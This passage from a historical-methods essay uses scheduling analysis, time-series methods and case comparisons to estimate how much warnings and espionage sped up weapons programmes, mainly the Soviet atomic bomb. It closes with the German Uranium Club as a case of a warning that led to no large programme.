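The warning saves a year on everything the government controls but only six months on the weapon. Without the warning, the weapon would have had to wait until month 72 for the fuel. With it, the fuel is ready in month 60, but the instrument doesn't arrive until month 66. If the company had needed until month 72 to deliver the instrument, the warning would have saved no time on the weapon, even though it caused the programme.

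The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, defines a project's *critical path* in *Ten Best Practices* as the longest path through its sequence of activities. This path determines the earliest date the project can finish. *Total float* is how far an activity can slip before it delays the whole project. With the warning, the fuel has six months of float and the design has 18.

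Historians can look for float. If engineers had a finished design but nothing to put in it, the design was not the constraint. Letters complaining about late deliveries and records of how long parts stayed in a warehouse are good evidence of what people were waiting for.

But a warning can sometimes ease a constraint. A frightened government might have paid the company to finish the instrument in month 60. The weapon would then have been ready that month, and the warning would have saved the full year. A crash programme saves time mainly by easing constraints like this one, so it matters what the extra money bought. A second team of designers would probably have saved no time. For an atomic bomb, the constraint might be the supply of uranium ore.

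### Ranges instead of single figures

The six-month answer assumes that the replacement cause would arrive after exactly 24 months, which it almost certainly would not. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* shows how much this can matter, using a plan for building a house. With a single figure for the length of each task, the house would be finished on 10 February. GAO then gave each task a range of lengths and ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer picks a random length for every task, works out the finishing date and repeats this thousands of times. The expected date became 25 February, and the chance of finishing by 10 February was only about 7 per cent. According to GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, one reason plans based on single figures are too optimistic is that where several paths meet, any of them may be late.

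The chemist's case can be calculated without a simulation. If the replacement arrives within 12 months, the fuel is at most six months late and still ready before the instrument, so the warning saves no time. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of this is 39 per cent. The median saving is about two months, and the average is about seven.

The other figures are uncertain as well. Changing one at a time, and keeping the rest at their original values, shows which of them matters most:

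| What changes | Average saving at one end of its range | Average saving at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement rate: 1 or 0.25 a year | 2 months | 19 months |
| Share of the delay recovered: 75 or 25 per cent | 2 months | 13 months |
| Instrument ready: month 72 or month 60 | 4 months | 12 months |

The replacement rate affects the answer most, so a historian with another month for archival research should use that month to find out who else might have gone to the government. With other ranges, a different input could matter most. For example, if the company's records showed only that the instrument would have been ready some time between month 50 and month 90, it might be better to study those records further.

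All three figures can also vary together. If each can take its original value or either end of its range above, and all 27 combinations are equally likely, there is a 37 per cent chance that the warning saved nothing. The median saving is two and a half months, the average is ten months, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the warning saved more than 29 months. "About six months" is a poor summary of these results because it leaves out both the large chance of no effect and the small chance of a very large one.

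These are gross effects, and the warning may also have slowed development. Suppose that officials, alarmed by the chemist, classify some research that the instrument company needs and delay the instrument by four months. The weapon is then ready in month 70 rather than month 66, and the original estimate falls from six months gross to two months net. A delay, like a speed-up, changes the completion date only if it affects the binding constraint. If the secrecy had delayed the design by four months instead, the weapon would still have been ready in month 66, because the design had 18 months of float.

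Subtracting four months from every outcome in the full distribution leaves an average net acceleration of about six months, but a 56 per cent chance that the warning delayed the weapon. Two people could therefore read the same estimate correctly and disagree about whether the warning sped up or slowed down the weapon, depending on whether they report the average or the more likely direction. It is best to report the average together with the chances of acceleration and delay.

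### Looking for a break in the trend

One can check this bottom-up estimate by looking at whether progress sped up after the warning. Medical researchers use a method called *interrupted time series* for this kind of question. They measure something repeatedly before and after an event, extend the earlier trend past the event, and treat the extended trend as what would have happened without the event.

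Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. They used 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart problems and found that admissions after the ban were about 11 per cent lower than the earlier trend implied. The general equation, as Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) give it in a correction to their article, is:

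Y = β0 + β1T + β2X + β3(T − T0)X

Y is the thing measured, T is time and T0 is the date of the event. X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β0 is the starting level and β1 is the slope of the trend before the event. β2 is the size of any sudden jump at the event, and β3 is any change in the slope afterwards.

For acceleration, the vertical distance above the old trend has to become a length of time:

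time ahead = distance above the old trend / slope of the old trend

Suppose the purity of the best fuel in the chemist's country had been rising by two percentage points a year. Three years after her warning, it is two points above the extended trend, or 12 months ahead, which agrees with the earlier estimate for the fuel. The weapon also had to wait for the instrument, so this lead does not mean that the weapon came a year early.

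The method works best when the effect comes quickly or after a known delay. Lopez Bernal and colleagues say that, because lung cancer can take a long and variable time to develop, it would have been a less suitable outcome than heart attacks for judging the smoking ban. They suggest using an intermediate measure, such as how many people smoke. The first test of a new weapon is an even worse outcome, because it happens once and may come years after the warning. The number of scientists working on the problem each month would be easier to analyse.

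They also insist that researchers decide what kind of change to expect before looking at the data. Someone who can choose between a jump and a change of slope, and try any delay from zero to five years, will often find a "break" that is due only to chance.

Even a real break from a trend doesn't show what caused it. Cottier used trends to estimate how early GPT-3 arrived. Extending the average trend in the computation used to train models put it 25 months early. Allowing for models that run well ahead of the average reduced this to two months, and a remark by a researcher at another laboratory suggested about 12. He gave the three estimates weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent and arrived at 11 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17. That interval excludes two of the three estimates, and Cottier says it should probably be wider. He thinks the most likely reason GPT-3 came early is that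 OpenAI was willing and able to spend more on computation, which he could not have learned from the trend.

The usual remedy is to compare with something the event did not affect. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes a project in which respected doctors encouraged their colleagues to use better drugs for heart attacks. According to the guide, prescribing also improved in hospitals that did not take part, so much of the improvement was already under way. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* compares England, where the act applied, with Scotland, where it did not.

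When no single comparison is good enough, researchers can build a *synthetic control*, an average of several unaffected cases, weighted to follow the affected case closely before the event. They then run a *placebo test*, which *Causal Data Fusion for Panel Data without a Pre-Intervention Period* (2024) describes. They treat each unaffected case as if it were the affected one, repeat the calculation, and check whether the real effect is unusually large. In another version, which *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) calls the usual approach to such checks, they pretend that the event happened earlier than it did. If the series diverges from its control after the false date but before the real one, something other than the event caused the divergence.

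These tests need a fair number of comparisons. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) surveys published applications and finds that most have a few dozen unaffected cases, though one analysis of Indonesia had only eight. If the event had no effect and all nine cases were otherwise alike, the affected case would still show the largest gap one time in nine, so a test with so few cases could never give strong evidence. It would be hard to find even eight technologies that resembled nuclear fission in 1938.

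Radar is perhaps the best comparison for the American uranium work, because the war pushed both forward and Einstein's letter was only about uranium. But the two competed for physicists. If the letter slowed radar by drawing physicists away from it, the comparison would overstate the letter's effect on uranium.

The biggest problem with having only one series is the timing of events. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* warns that results from a single series are usually ambiguous because other things happen at the same time, and that a shocking incident often leads to several reforms at once, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of any one of them. Separating effects is easier when events are far apart. For example, *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures* estimates separate effects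 on chickenpox in a Chinese city for a vaccination policy that began in July 2014 and for public health measures that began in January 2020.

The events of 1939 were much closer together. The news of fission reached America in January, war broke out in Europe in September, and Sachs saw Roosevelt in October. In a yearly series, the X for each of these events is 0 up to 1938 and 1 from 1940 on, so the equation can estimate only their combined effect. Monthly figures would separate January from October, but it would still be hard to separate the war from Sachs's visit less than six weeks later. There is also hardly any earlier trend to extend, because nobody knew about fission until the end of 1938.

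## The Soviet bomb: warnings, espionage and Hiroshima

In the autumn of 1941, spies told Moscow about British plans for an atomic bomb, but the Soviet government did not start a crash programme until August 1945. It received several other warnings in between, and we can see what it did after each. The programme produced its first test on 29 August 1949. The start of the programme and the date of the test need separate explanations, because stolen information that had not persuaded Stalin to build factories could still save time once he had decided to build them.

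### Warnings before 1945

Some Soviet physicists urged their government to take fission seriously before any spy did. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes a July 1940 letter in which three members of the Academy of Sciences asked for faster research and a state uranium reserve, so that the country would not fall behind. The same year, three physicists in Kharkov submitted a claim to have invented a uranium bomb. One of them, V.A. Maslov, then wrote to the defence commissar that a chain reaction in uranium could release a large amount of energy in a short time, and urged him to organise military work on it (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

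The Academy set up a uranium committee, but officials practically ignored the proposals for a bomb. According to Shamberg, most experts thought a technical solution was at least 15 to 20 years away. When Germany invaded in June 1941, nuclear research stopped. Igor Kurchatov, a leading nuclear physicist, turned to protecting ships from magnetic mines.

Much better evidence arrived that autumn. An agent in London sent Moscow the British MAUD report, which had concluded that a bomb was practical, according to the historian David Holloway, who interviewed many of the Soviet scientists (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy, names the likely source as John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official, though Cairncross later denied it. Nobody in Moscow acted on the report.

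In October 1941 the same British findings reached Roosevelt through Vannevar Bush and the Soviet government through a spy, which makes the comparison close to a natural experiment. Roosevelt told Bush to move as quickly as possible, while the Soviet government did nothing, so the findings alone can't explain either response. Holloway gives two reasons for the Soviet inaction. The German army was driving towards Moscow, and a bomb that would take two or three years to build would not help in time. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected a trap, because the material from his British spies seemed too good to be true.

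The best-known Soviet warning came from Georgy Flerov, a young physicist. He noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and he concluded that these countries were secretly developing nuclear weapons. He wrote to colleagues and officials, who ignored him, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin, arguing that it would be a disaster if other countries had the weapons first. OSTI dates this letter to April, while Shamberg dates it to the middle of the year.

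The influence of Flerov's letter is easy to overstate. Leonid Kvasnikov, an intelligence officer, had noticed the same silence in the journals and had asked agents abroad to find out who was working on uranium, so the government did not depend on Flerov for that inference. Shamberg says the letter was not decisive and merely added to numerous intelligence reports. A 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, in The New York Review of Books, also expresses doubt that the letter would have made a difference by itself.

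Reports about German research, which reached Stalin by another route, seem to have mattered more. On 28 September 1942 he signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. The Soviet Union was then fighting for Stalingrad, and it probably would not have spent anything on uranium without some kind of warning.

The Soviet government did not spend much on the project. In April 1944 Kurchatov, whom it had put in charge, had a laboratory with 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. A mine in Tajikistan had a target of four tons of uranium salts a year. That September, according to the Wilson Center, Kurchatov pleaded with Beria for more support. At the end of the year Beria took over the project from the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, whose management had frustrated Kurchatov, and the work sped up. But in May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for only about 400 more people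 for the laboratory. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the whole project had employed about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, in early 1945.

### Potsdam and Hiroshima

By the summer of 1945 the Soviet government had detailed information about the American bomb. In June, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, supplied a full description of the plutonium design. Beria learned from other reports that a test was expected on 10 July, and it took place six days after that date. Later that month, at the Potsdam Conference, President Harry Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive power.

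Witnesses disagree about Stalin's answer. Truman recalled Stalin saying that he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan, the British foreign secretary heard only "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter remembered a silent nod. Three Soviet officials wrote in their memoirs that Stalin said something like "we will have to speed up our project". If they are right, news of a successful test was enough to make Stalin want to speed up the project even before anyone had used a bomb in war.

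These men wrote long afterwards and knew what Stalin did next, so they could easily have dated his decision a few weeks too early. Holloway found no sign that Truman's remark changed Soviet plans for entering the war against Japan. But only about two weeks passed between the remark and the bombing of Hiroshima, and Stalin was in Germany for much of that time, so the lack of an order for a crash programme in that period proves little.

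Stalin's response to Hiroshima is much clearer. After the Americans bombed the city on 6 August, he brought his attack on Japan forward by 48 hours because he was afraid the war would end before he could join it. On 20 August he signed a decree creating a Special Committee under Beria to build an atomic bomb. According to Shamberg, the committee could give binding orders to any ministry. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and left much of the country in ruins. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in one way or another.

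### Proof, distrust and the end of the war

These events are strong evidence against the claim that detailed, accurate warnings are enough to start a crash programme. The Soviet government had such warnings for years and funded little more than a laboratory. The events are weaker evidence that proof of the bomb's power led to the Soviet crash programme, because other things also changed in the summer of 1945.

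One of these was the end of the war. Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, writes that Moscow could not afford to spend massively for uncertain gain while it was fighting Germany. But Germany surrendered in May, Soviet demobilisation began within weeks, and Fuchs described the plutonium bomb in June. If spare resources and good information had been enough to prompt a large programme, Beria and Kurchatov would probably have asked for reactors and factories rather than 400 more people. However, they may have asked only for what they expected to get, and the Soviet Union was still moving half a million troops to the Far East.

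The end of the war probably made a crash programme possible but was not enough on its own to make Stalin order one. If someone had demonstrated an atomic bomb in 1942, he might have wanted his own just as badly but lacked the resources to build it. Both Hiroshima and the end of the war may therefore have been necessary for him to order the programme in August 1945.

Beria's distrust of his sources is a more serious problem. If he thought the reports were a trap, the Soviet case may show only that leaders don't act on warnings they don't believe. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes a Soviet intelligence officer who wrote that Beria had suspected disinformation "from the beginning" and thought the enemy wanted to draw the Soviet Union into huge, useless expense. Shamberg says Stalin dismissed the first reports for the same reason. Intelligence officers had a motive to tell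 this story, because it made them look right and their superiors wrong.

There is also evidence that the distrust had limits. When Kurchatov read the MAUD report in late 1942, he told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought and that very good physicists had clearly written the report. Beria would hardly have expanded the project two years later if he had thought the intelligence was all a trick. But a leader who suspected the reports were false might well pay for a laboratory in case they were true, yet refuse to pay for reactors. Hiroshima ended that doubt because nobody could have faked the bombing.

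The history of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon that fuses light nuclei, helps to separate the effect of proof from other influences. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Fuchs passed on American ideas for such a bomb in 1948, and that the Soviet government set up two groups to study it. In the summer of 1949, its physicists recommended going ahead. Beria did not act at first because he was preoccupied with the atomic test in August, but five months after the test he still had not acted. At the end of January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February.

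Nobody had yet tested a hydrogen bomb, so proof that one worked can't have been the trigger. Truman's announcement was public evidence that a rival was committed to building the weapon, so Beria could believe it without trusting a spy. Hiroshima provided the same kind of evidence about the atomic bomb, along with proof that it worked. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that the Soviet leaders saw the bombing as directed against them, to make them more obedient in negotiations over Europe. Stalin may therefore have cared less that the bomb worked than that the Americans had it and were prepared to use it.

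Radchenko thinks Hiroshima was less of a shock to Stalin than people suppose. Stalin had known about the American project for years, and in November 1945 he told a Polish communist that armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars. In Radchenko's view, he wanted the bomb mainly as a status symbol. But Stalin made these remarks after the decree of 20 August, and they concern how frightened he was without suggesting another reason for the decree's timing.

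If the Americans had tested their bomb but never used it, Stalin would still have had Truman's remark and Fuchs's reports, and he would probably have received public confirmation eventually. Carnegie Quarterly quotes Holloway's judgement that Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had told him about theirs. Beria was already expanding the project. Hiroshima therefore seems more likely to have brought the crash programme forward by months, or perhaps a year or two, than by many years. The range is wide because this is a guess about what one secretive man would have done.

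### Why the test came in August 1949

Kurchatov originally promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947, but Beria later had to tell Stalin that the project could not keep to its schedule. The first test came in August 1949, about two years later than the Soviet government had planned but still earlier than the Americans had expected.

Obtaining uranium and turning it into plutonium took much of this time. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would find enough uranium. They had not prospected for it seriously, and American troops had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from part of Germany before handing the area to Soviet forces. But that spring a Soviet mission including the physicist Yulii Khariton had found about 100 tons of oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt. Khariton later told Holloway that Kurchatov had said this find saved a year in building the first experimental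 reactor.

Saving a year on the experimental reactor may have saved less than a year on the bomb. The bomb needed a much larger reactor to produce its plutonium, and that reactor needed its own supply of uranium. In 1946 the Soviet government discovered very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in its zone of Germany. The stolen oxide would have saved the full year only if engineers had to run the small reactor before they could design and build the larger one. They probably learned a lot from running the small reactor, but they could have done some of the work on the larger one while they waited for it.

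Most of the early uranium came from eastern Europe. A State Department paper of July 1949 estimated that the Soviet Union was obtaining 570–850 tons of uranium oxide a year, of which 470–700 tons came from outside its borders, mainly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. American analysts were wrong about much of the Soviet programme, but Holloway agrees with them about where the uranium came from. In 1951 about 200,000 of the project's workers were in eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany.

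According to The New York Review of Books, the experimental reactor started in December 1946, almost exactly four years after Enrico Fermi's in Chicago, and the production reactor started near Chelyabinsk in June 1948. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that engineers then had to shut the production reactor down for a year. The test came fourteen months after that reactor started, so a year-long shutdown would have left only about two months to make the plutonium, extract it and put it into a bomb. The shutdown was probably shorter than he remembered. Even so, trouble at this reactor may well have determined the date of the test, since design work could not make up for a lack of plutonium.

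Prisoners mined uranium ore in Central Asia and put up the production reactor's building, and Beria could send as many of them as he liked. This forced labour must have helped in a country short of workers, but it is difficult to say how much time it saved. With a decree from Stalin, Beria could also have taken soldiers or free workers from other projects. He had access to the prisoners because the project had top priority, so the total time saved by the crash programme already includes any time saved by forced labour, and we should not add it again.

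Speed also caused harm that a calculation of months saved does not include. In *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book by a veteran of that industry, Holloway (2004) says that the determination to achieve results quickly damaged the environment and led managers to neglect workers' health and safety.

### How much time the spies saved

Khariton, who became the bomb's chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. The information came mainly from Fuchs, who had begun passing on British research in late 1941. In 1944 he went to work at Los Alamos, where he learned about a problem that Soviet physicists could not have measured themselves, because they had no plutonium.

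Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early. The simplest kind of bomb, a *gun-type* bomb, fires one piece of material into another, so slowly that plutonium would blow itself apart before much of it had reacted. A plutonium bomb therefore needs *implosion*, in which explosives on all sides crush a ball of plutonium. Without Fuchs, Soviet designers might have spent years on a gun-type plutonium bomb and discovered their mistake only when the metal began to arrive. They might also have discovered it sooner, because Flerov had helped to discover spontaneous fission in uranium in 1940, so they knew what to look for, and the experimental reactor could have given them small samples of plutonium well before the production reactor did.

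Moscow also had sources other than Fuchs. According to OSTI, Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944 and supplied information on implosion, though less than Fuchs did. David Greenglass, an army machinist, worked on implosion in the same laboratory and sent reports through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. None of the three knew that the others were spying. Without Fuchs, Moscow would still have had Hall's and Greenglass's reports, so Fuchs alone saved it less time than all the spies did together.

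Yet Hall's reports also made Fuchs's more useful by confirming them. According to The New York Review of Books, Khariton's team did not fully trust what Fuchs had sent and verified all of it independently. Copying a stolen design therefore still required many of the experiments that an original design would have needed.

Most estimates are that espionage saved the Soviet Union between one and two years. OSTI says that espionage "probably hastened by at least 12-18 months" the first Soviet bomb. Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's book reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. The first Soviet test was in August 1949, so those dates imply a saving of between 16 and 40 months.

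The two estimates overlap, but they are not independent, because OSTI's historians cite Holloway's book for their figure, along with a history of the KGB by Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin. Neither publication shows a calculation. Carnegie Quarterly gives Holloway's reasons for thinking the Soviet Union would have succeeded fairly soon without spies. Soviet physicists had made good progress on chain reactions between 1939 and 1941, and they later developed a hydrogen bomb independently. These are good reasons to reject a delay of ten years, but they give little indication of whether the delay would have been one year or three.

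Testimony from participants is unusually unreliable here, because Kurchatov hid what the spies had sent. He proposed ideas from the stolen documents at seminars without saying where they came from, and colleagues admired his intuition. Many of them believed that they had solved problems whose answers he already had. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that when the history became public, a bitter dispute broke out in Russia over whether the scientists or the intelligence services deserved the credit. People on both sides were defending their institutions, and many also saw the dispute as a judgement on whether Russia could do original science.

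A better estimate would consider which steps the stolen information sped up. If the plutonium for a bomb was not ready until the summer of 1949, the bomb could not have been tested before then, even with a design finished in 1948. Copying the design would then have saved only the time between that summer and the date when Soviet designers would have finished their own. That would be six months if they could have finished by February 1950, or two years if they would have needed until the summer of 1951. Espionage also helped with other parts of the industry, so it may have made the plutonium available sooner too, which would have affected the test date more directly.

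The Soviet Union could also have built a gun-type bomb, which uses enriched uranium and does not require implosion. Holloway says that the country produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and that if it had done so earlier, its first bomb would have been of this simpler kind. Even if Soviet designers had failed at implosion, they could probably have tested a uranium bomb in 1951 or 1952. This agrees with the estimate in Carnegie Quarterly, but it holds only if the enrichment plants would have been ready as early without stolen information. They might have been ready sooner if plutonium had looked hopeless and the government had moved its best people to enrichment.

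### The Soviet-designed bomb of 1951

In September 1951 the Soviet Union tested its second atomic bomb, which its own scientists had designed. If we assume, perhaps wrongly, that without a copied design the country would have had its first bomb only then, the spies saved it almost exactly 25 months, near the top of the usual range of estimates.

There are two reasons to think the real baseline was earlier than this. First, Khariton's team gave priority to the American design because they wanted a test quickly. With no design to copy, they would have put more effort into their own from the start and probably finished it before 1951. Second, once the first test had succeeded, they had less reason to hurry with their own design.

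But the baseline may also have been later. Although the 1951 bomb's design was original, its designers had already built and tested the copy, and had learned from it how to make explosives, plutonium parts and detonators work together. They also knew from Fuchs that they needed implosion. A team with no spies would have had to learn these things by itself.

Since the errors run in opposite directions and nobody knows their sizes, the 1951 test sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the time saved. It shows that Soviet scientists could design a working bomb two years after the first test, which makes very long estimates hard to defend. American intelligence from the time does little to narrow the range. The CIA's *Soviet Atomic Energy Estimate* (1951), written a few weeks after the second explosion, found no reason to revise the agency's view of the Soviet programme.

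### A poor forecast makes a poor baseline

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), sent to Truman, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for the first Soviet test and mid-1953 as the "most probable" date. Against a mid-1953 baseline, the Soviet bomb came 46 months early. Someone who already believed that spies were responsible for its early arrival could then credit them with saving nearly four years.

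This would be a mistake even if the forecast had been good. A baseline describes what would have happened without the spies, but the CIA was trying to predict what would actually happen. The gap between its forecast and the real date therefore measures the CIA's error, which may have many causes. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* calls the forecasts "significantly off-base".

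*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how US forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946, US analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947, they doubted that the Soviet Union could produce one before 1953. On 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, they again forecast a bomb in mid-1953.

The analysts made two main mistakes. They estimated the Soviet timetable from the American project, although Soviet scientists had spies, captured German experts and published information to help them, and knew that a bomb could work. They also trusted prewar geological surveys, which led them to think that the Soviet Union had too little uranium. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet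 Union. The United States produced only three to five tons a year. The calcium was suitable for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium for such a programme, when they could have concluded that their uranium figures were wrong.

They made a similar mistake about reactors. The Soviet Union had been running a graphite reactor since 1946. The State Department paper of July 1949 did not rule out a graphite reactor, but it found no evidence of suitable graphite. It did report firm evidence that the Soviet Union was producing heavy water, which can replace graphite in a reactor. If Soviet reactors used only heavy water, the paper said, there could be no bomb before mid-1951.

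The CIA got one important fact right in its 1948 memorandum, which reported that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in the summer of 1947. This fits with Kurchatov's missed target, but the analysts had no way of knowing that the programme was late relative to a very ambitious plan. They could easily take the news as support for a date in the 1950s.

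The choice of baseline can even decide whether the bomb appears to have come early or late:

| Date used as the baseline | Where it comes from | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1947 | Kurchatov's original target | −20 months |
| Mid-1950 | Earliest date in the CIA's 1948 forecast | 10 months |
| January 1951 | British intelligence forecast, in Steury | 16 months |
| September 1951 | Test of the Soviet-designed bomb | 25 months |
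| Mid-1953 | "Most probable" date in the CIA's 1948 forecast | 46 months |

Only the fourth row tries to describe a world without a copied design. Kurchatov's target is no better a baseline than the CIA's forecast, because he already had Fuchs's information when he set it. He knew far more than the CIA about the Soviet programme and was still wrong by almost two years, in the opposite direction from the CIA.

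### From the warnings of 1939 to the Soviet bomb

If Hiroshima caused the Soviet crash programme, and the warnings of 1939 helped to cause Hiroshima, then Einstein and Szilard may have helped to give Stalin a bomb. On David Lewis's account of causation, this would follow if each event in the chain depended on the one before. But the effect is likely to shrink at each step, because other causes can make up for part of the delay that would have occurred without the warnings.

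Suppose, for illustration, that without the letter the American bomb would have come 12 months later. Soviet spies would still have been reporting on it, and Beria would still have been expanding his laboratory, so Stalin might have ordered his crash programme only six months later. By then Kurchatov would have had more uranium and a better reactor design, and might have made up half of that delay. The Soviet bomb would then have come three months later. Even the assumed 12 months is doubtful, since the letter may have had almost no effect on the date of the American bomb.

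The effect does not always shrink smoothly, though. The war with Japan was nearly over in August 1945, so if the American programme had run a few months later, the war might have ended before anyone used an atomic bomb. The United States could still have tested its bomb in secret, but Stalin would have had no destroyed city to respond to. A small delay in the American bomb could then have led to a much longer delay in the Soviet decision. The chain of events could therefore have weakened or amplified the letter's effect on the Soviet test. That effect was most likely small, but there is some chance that it was large.

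The Soviet Union also learned of Western warnings and physics independently of the bombing of Hiroshima. The MAUD report, which grew out of Frisch and Peierls's warning to the British government, was among the first documents that Kurchatov saw. In 1941 the physicists Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich relied on a paper that Peierls had published openly to estimate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, close to the figure in the MAUD report. Flerov's letter was a response to secrecy of the kind that Szilard had campaigned for in early 1939. Szilard wanted to hide fission research from Germany, but the lack of journal articles on it alerted Flerov in the Soviet Union. Stalin does not seem to have paid much attention to the letter, which weakens this example as an argument against secrecy.

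It is harder to say what the Soviet Union would have done if no other country had built a bomb. A. M. Petrosyants, who worked on the Soviet project, claimed in 1995 that without the German invasion his country could have had nuclear weapons within a couple of years. Shamberg rejects this as patriotism, and the later history supports him, since the programme took four years even with unlimited priority, stolen designs and German uranium.

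But Shamberg also suggests that without the war and the fear of a German bomb, nuclear weapons might not have appeared in the twentieth century. That seems much too strong. By 1941 physicists in at least three countries had worked out roughly how little uranium a bomb would need. Their governments might have waited a long time to pay for one in peacetime, but any government that paid for one would have given the others the same reason to hurry that Stalin had in 1945.

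## Comparing cases in which similar warnings had different results

In April 1939, months before Einstein wrote to Roosevelt, two chemists in Hamburg sent the German army a similar letter. Theirs is much less famous, probably because Germany never built an atomic bomb. Someone who studies only warnings that came before large programmes will miss letters like this one and overestimate what warnings can do.

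### Selecting on the outcome

*Selection on the outcome* means choosing cases because of how they turned out, then looking for what they have in common. Geddes (1990) explains in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that a researcher who does this collects "only half the information needed".

Geddes uses the example of a theory about economic growth. Scholars studying why some developing countries grew quickly usually looked at Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over workers and unions, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy to grow. Geddes scored labour repression in a much wider range of developing countries and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Repression explained only 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly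 more slowly. She adds that such a simple comparison can't disprove the theory, because allowing for other differences between countries might reveal an effect.

When Geddes looked only at East Asia, repression seemed to explain 56 per cent of the variation in growth. The region as a whole grew unusually fast, so choosing it introduced the same bias as choosing countries for their growth, even though nobody had picked these countries for that reason.

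Looking only at crash programmes can make warnings seem more influential than they were. Suppose a historian collects ten crash programmes and finds that warnings came before eight of them. Suppose also that there were 100 warnings altogether, 92 of which were not followed by a crash programme, and that two of the 25 similar technologies that drew no warning got crash programmes. The chance of a crash programme was then 8 per cent with or without a warning, which the historian could not have discovered from the ten programmes alone.

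The remedy is to look for cases of all four kinds, with or without a warning and with or without a large programme. In this table, a large programme is one that pays for industrial-scale production, not only research.

| | Large programme | No large programme |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | American atomic bomb; American missiles after 1957 | German, Japanese and British atomic bombs during the war; Soviet atomic bomb before August 1945; al-Qaeda's biological weapons |
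| **No comparable warning** | German V-2 rocket | Many ideas that left few records |

The V-2 belongs in the bottom row because it improved a known technology step by step and does not seem to have needed a warning about anyone else's rockets. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts its cost at about 2 billion marks and the cost of Germany's wartime nuclear research at about 10 million. The German government therefore spent roughly 200 times as much on the V-2, which nobody had warned it about, as on nuclear research.

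The bottom right cell is the hardest to fill because people rarely write about weapons that nobody feared or built. Without those cases, we can't calculate how often programmes start when there is no warning. But we can still ask why similar warnings led to large programmes in some places and not in others.

### Four countries after the discovery of fission

The two Hamburg chemists were Paul Harteck, a professor who advised the army, and his assistant Wilhelm Groth. They wrote to Erich Schumann, who directed research at the army's ordnance office. Weapons and Warfare, a history website, quotes their claim that the first country to use the new physics would have an "unsurpassable advantage" over the others. The letter was partly a sales pitch, but such an advantage would also endanger Germany if another country gained it.

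Germany organised its research sooner than the United States. That same month Abraham Esau, who headed the physics division of the Reich Research Council, gathered a group of scientists known as the Uranium Club, and the army took it over when war broke out. Roosevelt's committee did not meet until October. Esau worked for a different body from the one Harteck and Groth had written to, so German research would probably have started without their letter. Harteck also became one of the project's most important scientists, as Walker describes in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*. As with Szilard, the effect of his warning is hard to separate from the effect of his research.

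By early 1942, Germany and the United States had similar technical results. *New light on Hitler's bomb* (Karlsch and Walker, 2005) reports that a German army review in February estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of material. An American review the previous November had estimated 2 to 100 kilograms. In an overview for the Deutsches Museum, the historian Mark Walker considers the two projects comparable until the summer of 1942.

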